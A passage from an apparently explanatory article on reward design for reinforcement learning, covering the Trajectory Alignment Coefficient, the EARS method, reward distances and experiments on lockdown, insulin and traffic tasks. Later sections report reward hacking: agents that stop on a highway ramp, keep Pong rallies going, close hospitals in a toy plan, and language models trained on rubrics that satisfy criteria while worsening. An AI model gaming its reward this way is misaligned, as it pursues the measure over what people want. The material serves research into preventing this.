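When there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + TAC) / 2. A TAC of 0.67 means 83% of pairs are in the right order, and EARS's average TAC of 0.94 on r2 would mean about 97% are.

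TAC weights every pair equally, however much it matters. Suppose a crash returns 3, as under Knox's toy reward, and a successful drive returns 10. The gamble then returns 9.3, and the reward ranks both the gamble and the certain crash above staying parked. It gets the other four of the six pairs right, for a TAC of 0.33. A designer should read the list of disagreements as well as the score, and reject a reward that misranks a pair like either of these, whatever its score.

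Rescaling a reward doesn't affect its TAC, and neither does potential-based shaping, a way of adding hints to a reward without changing the task. The designer gives each situation s a potential Φ(s) and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

> γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole trajectory, the potentials in the middle cancel out. In the grid from the first section, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, with no discounting. A step towards the goal then adds 1 to the reward and a step away subtracts 1, so stepping back and forth adds nothing. Every trajectory that reaches the goal gets the same total bonus, equal to its starting distance, so the order of these trajectories doesn't change. Muslimani and colleagues prove that the order is preserved in tasks without an end, provided that the trajectories in each pair start from the same situation or the same distribution of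 situations.

### Two studies with practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues tested with 11 practitioners whether the TAC helps people choose between reward functions. The task was a version of Hungry-Thirsty, the grid task with food and water. Each participant saw 12 trajectories in the order that a supposed domain expert preferred, and then repeatedly chose between two reward functions. Participants saw only the reward functions in one condition, also saw the TAC of each in another, and saw both plus a chart of the rankings in a third.

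The researchers counted a choice as successful if agents trained on the chosen reward did better than agents trained on the rejected one. The success rate was 0.65 with the rewards alone, 0.93 with the TAC, and 0.95 with both the TAC and the chart. Participants also reported a lower mental workload with the TAC, about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.2 without it.

Instead of asking an expert, the researchers used a formula that ranked the 12 trajectories by the number of steps without hunger, the same measure they used to score the trained agents. A real expert would rank less consistently and might care about something the score leaves out. A real expert would also need time to make the ranking, and the study's comparison of working times did not include this.

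Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Another group of 11 practitioners tuned eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a small spacecraft should land between two flags. One of the researchers, acting as the expert, chose the better clip in each of 148 pairs, and the participants watched 15 of those pairs. All the participants could see the returns that their current weights gave to both clips in each pair, and six also saw the TAC, updated after each change.

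| | With the TAC (6 people) | Without it (5 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landings on the pad by agents trained on the final reward | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Standard error | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Average number of weight adjustments | 44 | 50 |

The researchers report that the difference in landings is statistically significant. But with five people, a mean of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20 are possible only if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four rewards almost never did. If one more person had found good weights, the average would have been about 0.40. The study is stronger evidence that people are bad at tuning eight weights by hand than that the TAC triples their success.

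Participants with the TAC reported a workload about 30% lower, but they still changed the weights 44 times on average. Muslimani and colleagues therefore had a computer choose the weights, using a smooth version of the TAC called Soft-TAC. For each pair of clips, Soft-TAC subtracts the other clip's return from the preferred clip's, multiplies the difference by a constant and applies tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1. The program looks for weights that maximise the average over all pairs.

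A mistaken answer to an obvious question can distort a Bradley-Terry fit. The flattening limits this damage because no single answer can contribute less than −1. When the researchers fitted the eight weights to the 148 answers this way, the resulting agents landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a Bradley-Terry fit, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Agents trained on the simulator's standard reward landed on the pad 100% of the time.

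Both studies used rollouts. Their clips came from agents that the researchers had trained, fully or partly, on various reward functions, which gave them a mix of good and bad behaviour that a designer without a simulator wouldn't have. Muslimani and colleagues suggest human demonstrations as another source. The formula needs only returns and rankings, so it works equally well on made-up lists of feature totals, but nobody has tested whether the resulting score is as useful to designers.

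A designer who fitted the weights to comparisons needs new comparisons to calculate the TAC, because she chose the weights to agree with the old answers, whether or not those answers were right. If the health officer and the reward agree on all 30 new pairs, the rate of disagreement on pairs of that kind is probably below 10%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 5% would take agreement on all of about 60 pairs.

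Ranking a whole set of trajectories provides more pairs for less effort than comparing two at a time, since a ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 pairs. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores based on 12 trajectories closely tracked scores based on 1,200. But that task has only four reward values, and a reward with more features probably needs a longer ranking.

### Measuring the distance to another reward

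Two other measures, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) and the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), calculate how far apart two reward functions are without training a policy or asking a person. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) describe both in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*.

EPIC first removes any potential-based shaping from the two rewards, so that a hint added to one of them doesn't make them look different. To do this, it replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ with:

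> R(s, a, s′) + average of [ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

The capital letters stand for situations and actions drawn at random from a set of recorded steps. If a reward consists only of shaping, the terms cancel and the adjusted reward is zero everywhere. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over many steps and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ) / 2). The distance is 0 if the rewards are equivalent and 1 if they are exact opposites.

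The random draws can combine situations that never follow one another. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A neural network that learned its reward from real movements may give meaningless rewards for such a step. DARD avoids most of these cases by drawing the next situation from a model of the environment, so the designer needs such a model. In two simulated tasks, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did.

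Both measures are useful in experiments, where the researchers know the true reward and want to see how close a method came to it. In practice, the designer doesn't know the health officer's true reward and is trying to find it. The designer can still measure the distance between two candidates, such as the rewards before and after the last ten questions, but a small distance could mean that both are wrong in the same way.

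Correlation can also hide differences between rewards that share one enormous penalty. Suppose two insulin rewards both subtract ten trillion for a death but differ on everything else. If the recorded steps include a death, the correlation will be almost exactly 1, even though policies trained on the two rewards would choose different treatments for patients who survive.

### Behaviour that nobody listed

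A high score is evidence of alignment only for the kinds of trajectory that the designer included. Muslimani and colleagues warn that if the trajectories all come from one part of the task, the TAC may miss misalignment elsewhere, and they recommend choosing trajectories that show different kinds of behaviour. Someone still has to think of those behaviours or find them in recordings. The crash and the parked car make a good test because crashing is a well-known way for driving to go wrong.

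The benchmark rewards r1 and r2 differ only in the penalty for tightening restrictions while few people are infected. If no trajectory in the test set includes such a step, each trajectory has the same return under r1 as under r2. r2 would then score a perfect 1 even if the health officer's wishes matched r1, and adding more pairs without such a step wouldn't lower that score.

Policy training makes such gaps more dangerous because it searches for the trajectories with the highest return, and these may be ones that no person would think to write down. A reward can therefore agree with people on nearly every pair they judged and still lead to bad behaviour.

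The designer can do a little of this search by hand. She can imagine how someone who cared only about the score would maximise it, write down that trajectory and calculate its return. If the reward is for progress, she might try a trajectory in which the car drives in circles. If its return is higher than that of a car that reaches its destination, she has found a loophole and can add the trajectory to the test set. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* also checks for loopholes, but its method starts from the behaviour of already trained policies.

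## How well it has worked in experiments

Nearly all the evidence on building a complete reward function without environment data comes from one set of experiments, in which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on three simulated tasks. For each task, they took two reward functions from the benchmark by Pan and colleagues and treated each in turn as the ground truth for what the stakeholder wanted.

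| Task | Length | What r1 scores | What r2 scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lockdown | 192 days | Critical illness, strict stages, changes of stage, tightening while few people are infected | The same without the last term |
| Insulin | 5,760 steps of five minutes (20 days) | Unhealthy blood sugar, insulin used, death | Cost of insulin, low blood sugar, death |
| Traffic | 300 steps | Closeness to a target speed, tailgating, harsh acceleration | Average speed of all vehicles |

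In the insulin task, the agent chooses each dose based on the last four hours of blood sugar readings and doses. In the traffic task, it controls the acceleration of up to ten self-driving cars on a highway shared with simulated human drivers.

EARS learned each reward from either 1,000 simulated comparisons without mistakes or 2,000 with some mistakes. The researchers used the TAC to measure how well each reward ranked 500 recorded trajectories. The TAC is 1 when the ranking matches the ground truth and about 0 when it is random. They repeated the procedure three times, including the conversation used to design the features, and averaged the results. They used the same settings for every task and did not tune them against the TAC.

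The 500 trajectories form 124,750 pairs, which is plenty for calculating the TAC. When Muslimani and colleagues calculated the TAC from different numbers of human preferences in a racing game, its average hardly changed, although its values varied more when they used fewer preferences.

The source of the trajectories matters more. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a policy on the ground-truth reward, saved it at various points during training, and recorded what each saved version did. The early versions are probably bad in several ways at once, so a crude reward can rank them below the later ones. For example, if the patient died in half of the insulin trajectories, a reward that penalised death and ordered all the other pairs at random would have a TAC of about 0.5.

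### Simulated answers fitted to the test

With 2,000 noisy answers, EARS had average scores of 0.73 and 0.94 for the two lockdown rewards, 0.74 and 0.71 for the two insulin rewards, and 0.90 for traffic r2. If ties are rare, even the lowest of these scores means about 86% of pairs were in the right order.

These scores are probably too optimistic because the researchers fitted their simulated stakeholder to the same 500 trajectories they used to test EARS. The ground-truth rewards score individual steps, so they can't score an imagined trajectory, which is only a list of totals. The researchers therefore answered all of EARS's questions with a second scoring rule that works on totals. They chose the rule that best reproduced the ground truth's ranking of the test trajectories.

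The fitted rule can hide a missing feature. Suppose the language models listed illness, strictness and changes of stage as features for lockdown r1, but missed tightening while few people are infected. The reward r1 subtracts up to 10 for each such tightening and 0.02 for an ordinary change of stage. If one change in 20 in the test trajectories is a tightening with nobody infected, the average extra penalty is 0.5 per change. The fitted rule may then subtract about 0.52 for every change, because that weight best reproduces the test ranking. EARS would learn this weight from the answers and get a respectable score.

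A real health officer would not give the simulated answers, because she minds an ordinary change very little. Her answers would lead to a weight of about 0.02, so unjustified tightening would have almost no effect on the reward. The reward would also misrank many of the test trajectories that EARS ranked correctly with the help of the simulated answers.

It would be better to test the rule on trajectories from a different source, such as policies trained on other rewards. Fitting it to half of the existing trajectories and testing on the other half wouldn't solve this problem, because both halves would contain the same mixture of behaviour. It would also help to know the fitted rule's TAC. If the rule only scored 0.75 on lockdown r1, EARS learned almost everything the answers contained and the features were the problem. If it scored 0.99, EARS lost a lot of information between the answers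 and the weights.

The experiments with simulated answers mainly show that a program can recover weights from questions about imagined trajectories when the answers suit its features. This is still useful to know because many of those trajectories may be physically impossible. The experiments in which a language model answers the questions don't rely on answers that suit the program's features, because the language model is given only a description of what the stakeholder wants.

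### Having a language model write the reward directly

A designer who wants to avoid rollouts could also skip the comparisons and have a language model write the reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this direct prompting and use it as the main alternative to EARS.

The approach derives from methods that use rollouts. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), Kwon, Xie and colleagues gave a language model a description of the desired behaviour and had it judge whether an agent's behaviour fitted the description. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues had a model write several reward functions as code. Their system trains a policy on each, reports the results to the model and asks for better versions. *Text2Reward* (2023) also has a model write code, which the model can revise after people comment on the trained robot's behaviour.

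To compare methods without rollouts, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the trial runs and revisions from the approach used by *Eureka* and its successors. The model gets a task description and a list of the observed variables, then writes a Python reward function, which is used uncorrected. This comparison is fair for a designer who can't run policies, but *Eureka* and its successors will probably do better than these scores suggest for a designer who can.

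The researchers tested three versions of the prompt. One contained no information about what the stakeholder wanted. The other two each added a description that EARS's language model also received, either the "realistic" one or the more detailed "privileged" one, which a language model wrote after seeing the ground-truth code.

Without a description, the model has no information about whether the stakeholder wants r1 or r2, so it can only write a reward that seems sensible. Its rewards scored no higher than 0.08 on lockdown r1, averaged 0.16 on insulin r1 and scored no higher than 0.20 on insulin r2. On traffic r2 they averaged 0.67, presumably because faster traffic is the obvious goal. EARS did better on the lockdown and insulin rewards, as expected, since it had thousands of answers about what the stakeholder prefers.

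The descriptions helped a lot on two of the rewards. Direct prompting scored 0.94 on traffic r2 with the realistic description and 1.00 with the privileged one. On insulin r2, it scored 0.79 and 0.84. All four scores are higher than those of EARS on the same rewards with 2,000 noisy answers. Traffic r2 is just the average speed, so one line of code is enough. Insulin r2 is the sum of a few costs, and the privileged description gives the cost of insulin relative to the cost of low blood sugar. Asking a stakeholder a thousand questions seems unnecessary if she can describe a reward this simply.

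Direct prompting did badly on r1 in all three tasks, never scoring above 0.37 even with the privileged descriptions, which state how the terms trade off. One likely reason is that those descriptions leave out other numbers. The lockdown description includes a penalty for tightening restrictions while infections are "negligible or very low", but gives no threshold. With r1's limit of 0.5%, the penalty for tightening while 0.4% are infected is 0.4. If a model wrote the same formula with a limit of 1%, the penalty would be 3.6, nine times as large. The traffic description similarly mentions a target speed, a safe following gap and a comfort limit without giving their values.

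Missing numbers can't fully explain direct prompting's low scores. The privileged description of lockdown r2 gives all the exchange rates and leaves out only the curve for strict stages, yet direct prompting averaged just 0.58 with it, compared with 0.68 with the vaguer description. Perhaps the model picked the wrong variables from the 312 available or added unrequested terms.

Results also varied a lot between runs. With the realistic description of insulin r1, the average was 0.27 with a standard error of 0.29, about what three runs scoring 0.85, 0 and 0 would give. A designer who uses direct prompting should therefore generate several reward functions and compare them with the checks in the previous section.

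### The same descriptions with EARS

The fairest test gives both methods the same description. Direct prompting turns it straight into code, while EARS has a language model answer its questions from it. These are the average TACs:

| | Prompting, realistic | EARS, realistic | Prompting, privileged | EARS, privileged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lockdown r1 | 0.37 at most | 0.43 at most | 0.14 at most | 0.32 |
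| Lockdown r2 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin r1 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin r2 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic r1 | 0.27 | about 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic r2 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

EARS scored higher in at least nine of the 12 comparisons, but most of the differences are small. With only three runs per method, none of the differences on lockdown r2, insulin r2 or traffic r2 is larger than about one standard error. Most of them favor EARS, which is some evidence that it is slightly better on these rewards.

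EARS had a large advantage only on insulin r1, where it scored about 0.6 higher with both descriptions. Both methods could have drawn on the medical literature to score blood sugar, because r1 uses a risk measure published there, so the difference may come from how they set the penalty for death. Suppose a model writes a reward that subtracts 1,000 for a death and 1 for each step with poor blood sugar. If blood sugar is poor throughout, a patient who dies after two days has a return of −1,576, while one who survives all 20 days has a return of −5,760, so this reward ranks the death higher. The mistake is easy to miss without adding up the steps, because 1,000 looks so much larger than 1. EARS's questions are about totals over the whole trajectory, so a model answering them would be much less likely to make this mistake. It is unclear whether the prompted rewards had this fault.

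EARS clearly lost on traffic r1 with the realistic description, scoring about 0 against 0.27. This may be partly because r1, the ground truth, conflicts with the description. The description calls safety "the absolute baseline", so a language model that follows it should prefer almost any trajectory without a collision to any trajectory with one. But under r1 a crash can score higher than slow, jerky driving. If the test trajectories include collisions, a reward that treats them as terrible would disagree with r1 on those pairs and score lower.

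That can't be the whole explanation, because direct prompting had the same description. EARS also scored only 0.20 with the privileged description, and its three runs varied widely. Neither method produced a usable reward for this task.

The language model's answers sometimes led to better rewards than the simulated ones. On insulin, EARS scored between 0.84 and 0.95 with the language model and between 0.71 and 0.74 with 2,000 noisy simulated answers. On the lockdown rewards, it did much worse with the language model, scoring at most 0.74 on r2, compared with 0.94 with the simulated answers. One possible reason for the insulin result is that the simulated stakeholder made mistakes at random, while the majority vote removed some of the language model's mistakes. On lockdown, the simulated answers may have benefited more from being fitted to the test trajectories.

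EARS also needs 3,000 language model queries for 1,000 questions, whereas direct prompting needs one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge this difference but didn't test direct prompting with the same number of queries. With 3,000 queries, a designer could generate hundreds of reward functions, have the model compare their rankings of some imagined trajectories, and keep the best. This might close some of the gap, given how much the prompted rewards varied between runs.

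### Compared with learning from real trajectories

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also compared EARS with two methods that learn from pairs of recorded trajectories. They ran each method five times and used the ground-truth reward to generate the preferences.

Offline-RLHF uses the observed variables at every step, while Learning To Rank Real Trajectories (LTRRT) uses only each variable's total over the trajectory. LTRRT produces a ranking rather than a reward function, so it can't be used directly to train a policy. EARS needed far fewer comparisons than Offline-RLHF and usually matched or beat LTRRT.

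The methods that used recordings had an advantage over EARS. Their recordings and the test trajectories both came from policies trained on the ground-truth reward, so these methods learned from the same sort of behaviour that the test contained. EARS learned from lists of totals drawn at random.

In other respects, the comparison favoured EARS. According to the paper's appendix, Offline-RLHF feeds a neural network one long list of the variables from every step. A lockdown trajectory has 312 variables at each of 192 steps, which makes about 60,000 inputs. An insulin trajectory has 96 variables at each of 5,760 steps, which makes over 550,000. The network's first layer has 64 units, so that layer alone has about 3.8 million weights for the lockdown task and 35 million for the insulin task. A few thousand comparisons are far too few to determine that many weights.

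Preference learning normally applies the same small network to every step and adds up its outputs, so it has to learn only once that critical illness is bad, instead of separately for each of the 192 days. The paper's main text describes Offline-RLHF as learning a reward for individual steps, which contradicts the appendix. If the appendix is right, the version of Offline-RLHF tested was much weaker than a standard one, and beating it is little evidence that imagined trajectories help.

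LTRRT is a more serious competitor because it has only one input per variable. But it uses the raw variables, and EARS did badly with those. So EARS may have done well because of its features rather than because imagined trajectories are as informative as real ones.

A better experiment would fit the same kind of weighted sum to the same designed features, varying only whether each comparison is between two real trajectories or two imagined ones. Real trajectories might do worse because strict restrictions and high infection rates often occur together in recordings, which makes their weights hard to separate. Imagined trajectories can vary one without the other, but real trajectories cover the trade-offs that actually arise. Until somebody runs this experiment, the safest conclusion is that imagined trajectories can provide a lot of information for fitting a simple reward function, but there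 is no reliable estimate of how they compare with real ones.

### Engineers' rewards as stand-ins for wishes

A high score in these experiments means that EARS recovered a formula that engineers wrote for a benchmark. The insulin rewards show that such a formula can be far from what anyone wants. Pan and colleagues treated the cost-based reward, r2, as the true objective of a patient who can't afford expensive treatment, and the health-based reward as the faulty substitute. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* does the reverse, treating putting health first as the true objective and cutting costs as the fault. The EARS experiments treat both rewards as true.

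The details of the formulas are also strange. Pan and colleagues based r2 on a price of $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit for low blood sugar. Under the formula, a patient whose blood sugar was too low for an entire year would incur the cost of ten visits, which is less than most doctors would expect.

Insulin r1 has a worse problem. All its terms are penalties, and death ends the trajectory, so no further penalties accrue. Suppose two patients each lose 5 points per step because of poor blood sugar, and one dies after one day and the other after ten. Both lose ten trillion points for dying, but the first has lost another 1,440 and the second another 14,400, so r1 ranks the earlier death higher. A method that learned a doctor's actual preferences would rank these patients in the opposite order, which would lower its TAC.

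Benchmark rewards are still useful for testing because the researchers know the true reward and can measure the error exactly. They are also hard enough to separate good methods from bad ones. But testing on them can't show whether EARS would capture preferences that people find difficult to put into a formula, which is the main reason to ask people for comparisons.

These rewards may also have been in the language models' training data. Pan and colleagues published their paper and released data from it years before Gemini 3 existed, so the model could have memorized which features the benchmark uses. Direct prompting without a description suggests that it didn't simply reproduce the formulas, since the resulting code for the insulin task scored poorly on both r1 and r2. But a description could still help it recall the features or formulas. A simple way to check would be to change the rewards,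 for example by adding a penalty for waking the patient at night, and see whether EARS does as well on the new versions.

If the model wrote a good blood sugar feature because its training data covered the standard risk measure, that is a fair advantage, since it would have the same one in a hospital. But it may do worse on tasks with no literature behind them, such as a factory's own scheduling problem, where it would have to design features with much less help.

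### Tests that nobody has run

There is still no study with human stakeholders, and it would need a different test because there would be no ground-truth formula. Doctors or health officers could, for example, build a reward with EARS and then rank some recorded trajectories, and the researchers could use those rankings to calculate the TAC.

Ranking entire trajectories could be tedious when each covers 20 days of blood sugar readings. Muslimani and colleagues found that excerpts of at least 500 steps gave about the same TAC as whole trajectories of 2,040 to 12,407 steps in their racing game. But their preferences were about aggressive and timid driving, which probably shows throughout a race. In the blood sugar task, 500 steps cover less than two days, so an excerpt of that length could easily miss a dangerous night of low blood sugar.

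Shi and Knox say their paper covers only process and theory, so their three steps have not been tested as a whole. They hope to use their method in a setting similar to that of EARS, with a language model guiding the conversation. That would also be a chance to test EARS's features together with the centre method's questions.

The EARS paper appeared in September 2026, and no other group seems to have repeated its experiments yet. Most other recent work on automated reward design still relies on trained policies, at least for evaluation. For example, *RDA* (2026), which presents a system called Reward Design Agent, trains three policies per task, records five videos of each, and has the language model GPT-4.1 rate each video four times for how well the behaviour matches the instruction, for a total of 60 ratings per task. It uses GPT-4.1 instead of the newer GPT-5 to reduce the risk of bias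 between the model that writes the rewards and the model that judges them.

The RDA scores aren't comparable with the TAC, because they measure how a policy behaves, while the TAC measures how a reward ranks trajectories. The researchers calculate RDA scores by dividing a five-point rating by 5, so if the lowest rating is 1, a policy that completely ignores the instruction still scores 0.2. But ratings of this kind would suit EARS, since they compare behaviour with the stakeholder's description and don't need a benchmark formula. For traffic r1, they could show whether EARS's reward was worse than the prompted one or just treated collisions differently from r1.

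Getting such ratings would require training policies on the EARS rewards, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose not to do. They argue that training would take a lot of resources, that finding the best policy for a learned reward is intractable in these tasks, and that the TAC is more informative because it covers all the test trajectories instead of only the highest-ranked ones. The TAC is a reasonable measure of how similar two rewards are overall, but the highest-ranked trajectories matter most to someone who wants to use the reward, because training pushes the agent towards them.

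Training policies can't be too expensive for researchers either, because two of the three EARS authors had already trained them on the same three tasks for *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. That paper reported each policy's performance on a scale where an existing reference policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 1. Placing EARS on the same scale would take 18 training runs, one for each of the three EARS runs on each of the six ground truths. The result is hard to predict from the TAC, because the same paper found that small changes in a reward can greatly change how well the trained policy performs.

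## Errors that appear only once a policy is trained

Training a policy can expose errors in the reward that every earlier check missed, and just one of these errors can do a lot of damage.

### One bad plan in a hundred

Suppose a city has 100 possible plans for an epidemic, and the health officer rates them from 1 (worst) to 100 (best). The reward function penalizes the number of critically ill people in hospital, and it matches her ratings exactly for 99 of the plans. In the plan she rates lowest, the city closes its hospitals, so the number of patients in them falls to zero and the reward function gives the plan 101.

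The 100 plans make 4,950 pairs, and the reward function ranks 98% of them as the designer does. Its TAC is 0.96, slightly higher than the 0.94 that EARS averaged on lockdown r2. A policy that maximizes this reward will close the hospitals every time, but if the designer checks 30 random pairs, there is a 55% chance that none of them includes the plan that closes the hospitals.

The TAC can also understate the quality of a reward function. A reward function that ranks the best 50 plans correctly but reverses the order of the worst 50 has a TAC of only 0.51, yet a policy that maximizes that reward will choose the best plan.

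How much harm the error does depends on how thoroughly the agent searches. Suppose the agent tries some plans at random and keeps the one with the highest reward. These are the average results:

| Plans tried | Reward of the chosen plan | Its value to the health officer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51.5 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 92.4 | 82.8 |
| 100 | 100.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 101.0 | 1.7 |

With ten tries, the agent rarely finds the closed hospitals, so the reward is a good guide, but with 500 it almost always finds them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern in language models, where a high score goes with real quality early in training but becomes unreliable once the outputs differ too much from the data the score was based on.

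### When a small error guarantees a good policy

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2024) shows formally that a low error on the data doesn't guarantee low regret, which is measured for a whole policy under the true reward. A short derivation shows what else is needed to guarantee low regret.

Let ε be the average error in the learned reward's returns over the trajectories in the data. Let C be a number such that the trained policy produces no trajectory more than C times as often as the data contain it, and let C* be the same for the truly best policy. Then:

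> regret ≤ (C + C*) × ε

The trained policy's expected return under the learned reward differs from its true expected return by at most C × ε, because each error in the learned reward is at most C times as common under the policy as in the data. For the same reason, the two returns differ by at most C* × ε for the best policy. The trained policy scores at least as high on the learned reward as the best policy does, so its true return is lower than the best policy's by at most the sum of these two bounds.

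In the example, suppose the data contain each of the 100 plans equally often. The error on the closed hospitals is 100, so the average error is 1. Each policy always produces one plan, so C and C* are both 100. The formula's upper limit on regret is therefore 200, and the actual regret is 99. If the closed hospitals make up only one in 10,000 of the recordings, the average error falls to 0.01, but C rises to 10,000 and the regret is still 99.

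A low error is therefore enough only if it is small relative to how often the data contain the trajectories a policy could produce. No set of recordings can cover all of these trajectories. With three choices a day for 192 days, the lockdown task has about 10^92 possible action sequences.

One way to keep C small is to stop the policy from straying far from behaviour that the data cover. Developers of language models often do this by subtracting a penalty from the return, where β sets its strength:

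> maximise: expected return − β × (distance from a reference policy)

If the reference policy is poor, a strong penalty for deviating from it keeps the new policy poor too, while a weak penalty lets the new policy exploit errors in the reward.

A weighted sum can provide a better guarantee if its features are complete. Suppose the health officer's preferences really are a weighted sum of the listed features, and the designer has found each weight to within a known error. Then:

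> regret ≤ sum over features of (error in the weight) × (difference between the two policies' expected totals)

Suppose the designer estimates how many strict days are as bad as one point-day of illness, with an error of at most 0.1, and how many are as bad as one change of stage, with an error of at most 0.02. If the trained policy and the best policy differ by at most 100 point-days and 50 changes of stage, the regret is at most 0.1 × 100 + 0.02 × 50 = 11 strict days. The bound holds even for trajectories that nobody has imagined, which is a strong argument for a reward with a few well-chosen features.

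The guarantee no longer holds if the list omits an outcome the health officer cares about. The reward then doesn't penalize harm to that outcome, so the agent may make it as bad as possible for even a slight improvement in the others.

It also fails if a feature measures a means instead of an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs a case in which even a small reward for a means makes the best policy pursue it forever. Suppose the agent gets 1,000 points for reaching the goal but then needs 100 steps to reach it again, an average of 10 points per step. If the designer also gives 50 points for each step spent in a place from which the goal is reachable, the agent earns five times as much by staying there.

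Comparisons can produce this mistake even when every answer is correct. In a small test world, an agent should water as many tomatoes as possible, and each tomato counts only once. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports that after 1,800 preferences, a standard online method had learned to reward the agent whenever it entered a square with a tomato. This reward agreed with the preferences, since trajectories that visited more tomatoes had always been preferred, but the policy trained on it stayed at a single tomato.

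### Faulty rewards on the same three tasks

Pan and colleagues measured what happens when agents get better at maximizing a faulty reward. They chose nine pairs of rewards, each with one true and one faulty. Seven pairs were for versions of the lockdown, insulin and traffic tasks, and two were for an Atari game. They trained agents on the faulty reward and scored them by the true one. They made the agents more capable mainly by using larger neural networks, the largest of which had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

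| Task | Fault in the reward | Did true performance fall? | Was the drop sudden? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Lockdown | Penalty for illness too small | No | No |
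| Lockdown | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In three of these cases, the reward had the right terms but the wrong weights, and performance fell in one of them. Performance fell in all of the other four, where the reward measured the wrong thing, left something out or measured only part of the road. Comparisons can correct the weights but not the list of features, so they address the kind of fault that lowered performance less often here. However, the researchers chose the faults, and seven cases are too few to estimate how often each kind does harm.

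The sudden drops came with a change in behaviour. In one traffic task, self-driving cars have to join a highway from a ramp. Cars controlled by smaller networks merged and slowed the other traffic a little, while those controlled by larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged.

Stopping can earn a higher reward than merging, even though the passengers in the stopped car never get home. In a made-up example, 20 cars are driving at 30 metres per second. If another car merges at 20 and slows them all to 27, the average speed of the 21 cars is 26.7. If that car stops instead, the others stay at 30 and the average is 28.6.

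In the lockdown task, the larger networks tightened restrictions much earlier than the smaller ones. This kept both illness and average restrictions low, so it looks like good planning by those two measures. Pan and colleagues count it as a failure because strict rules without visible infections could cause unrest. Whether it is a failure depends on how much the stakeholder cares about political backlash.

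Sudden drops are a problem for anyone who tests a reward on a small agent before training a bigger one. The small agent may behave well because it can't find the loophole, and its results can't be used to predict where the drop will come.

Factors besides network size also affected the true reward. Giving the traffic agents finer control over their acceleration left the faulty reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More COVID testing gave the lockdown agent better information but slightly lowered its true reward. One of the Atari rewards seemed harmless when the researchers enlarged the network, but training on it for longer first raised and then lowered the true reward.

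A positive correlation between the two rewards didn't prevent any of this. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation over 30 trajectories from each trained policy and found it was negative for only one pair, in which speed replaced commute time. The correlations were still high after training, though lower than at the start. Pairs with very high correlations didn't show the problem, so a high correlation offers some reassurance, but only a limited amount.

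The test by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could also easily have missed behaviour like the stopped cars, because its trajectories came from policies that were not trained to maximise the learned reward, so training did not push them to exploit loopholes in it.

### Endless rallies in Pong

The best-known evidence against learning a reward from early feedback alone is a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues. In one variation of their online loop, they collected comparisons only at the beginning, then trained the agent on the resulting reward. A program that knew the true score supplied about 5,500 answers per game.

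In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win them, and kept rallies going indefinitely by repeating the same sequence of moves. The researchers explain that the agent's behaviour changed during training, so the reward had captured only part of what mattered. They concluded that human feedback generally has to continue while the agent learns.

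The Pong experiment is good evidence that a reward can fail when its data cover only early behaviour, but weak evidence that every reward needs feedback from rollouts. Rewards built from made-up outcomes may not need it. An untrained Pong player loses many points and wins very few, so the early clips probably contained plenty of evidence that losing is bad and little that winning is good. A designer who lists "points won" and "points lost" as features can ask people about both before any games are played. A reward with only those two weights also gives a policy far fewer loopholes to exploit than the experiment's neural network did.

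### Grading rubrics for language models

For questions without a checkable answer, language model developers now often write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. Another model judges whether each response meets each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the results. Here too, developers can fix the rubric before training or revise it during training as they see the model's responses.

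*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), from Scale AI and the University of Arizona, provides the most direct comparison between fixed rubrics and rubrics extended during training. Its method adds criteria based on differences between the current model's responses and those of a reference model. This improved results by up to 8% over training with fixed rubrics alone, though that was the largest gain across several benchmarks and the typical gain was presumably smaller. The improvement suggests that people who write a rubric in advance miss criteria that become apparent from the responses.

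*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a model before and after training with fixed rubrics. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubrics, but judges of the same class preferred the original when they rated overall quality without them. The trained model had learned to satisfy the listed criteria but had become worse in ways the rubrics didn't mention, such as accuracy, relevance and brevity. Using a better judge to apply the rubrics reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

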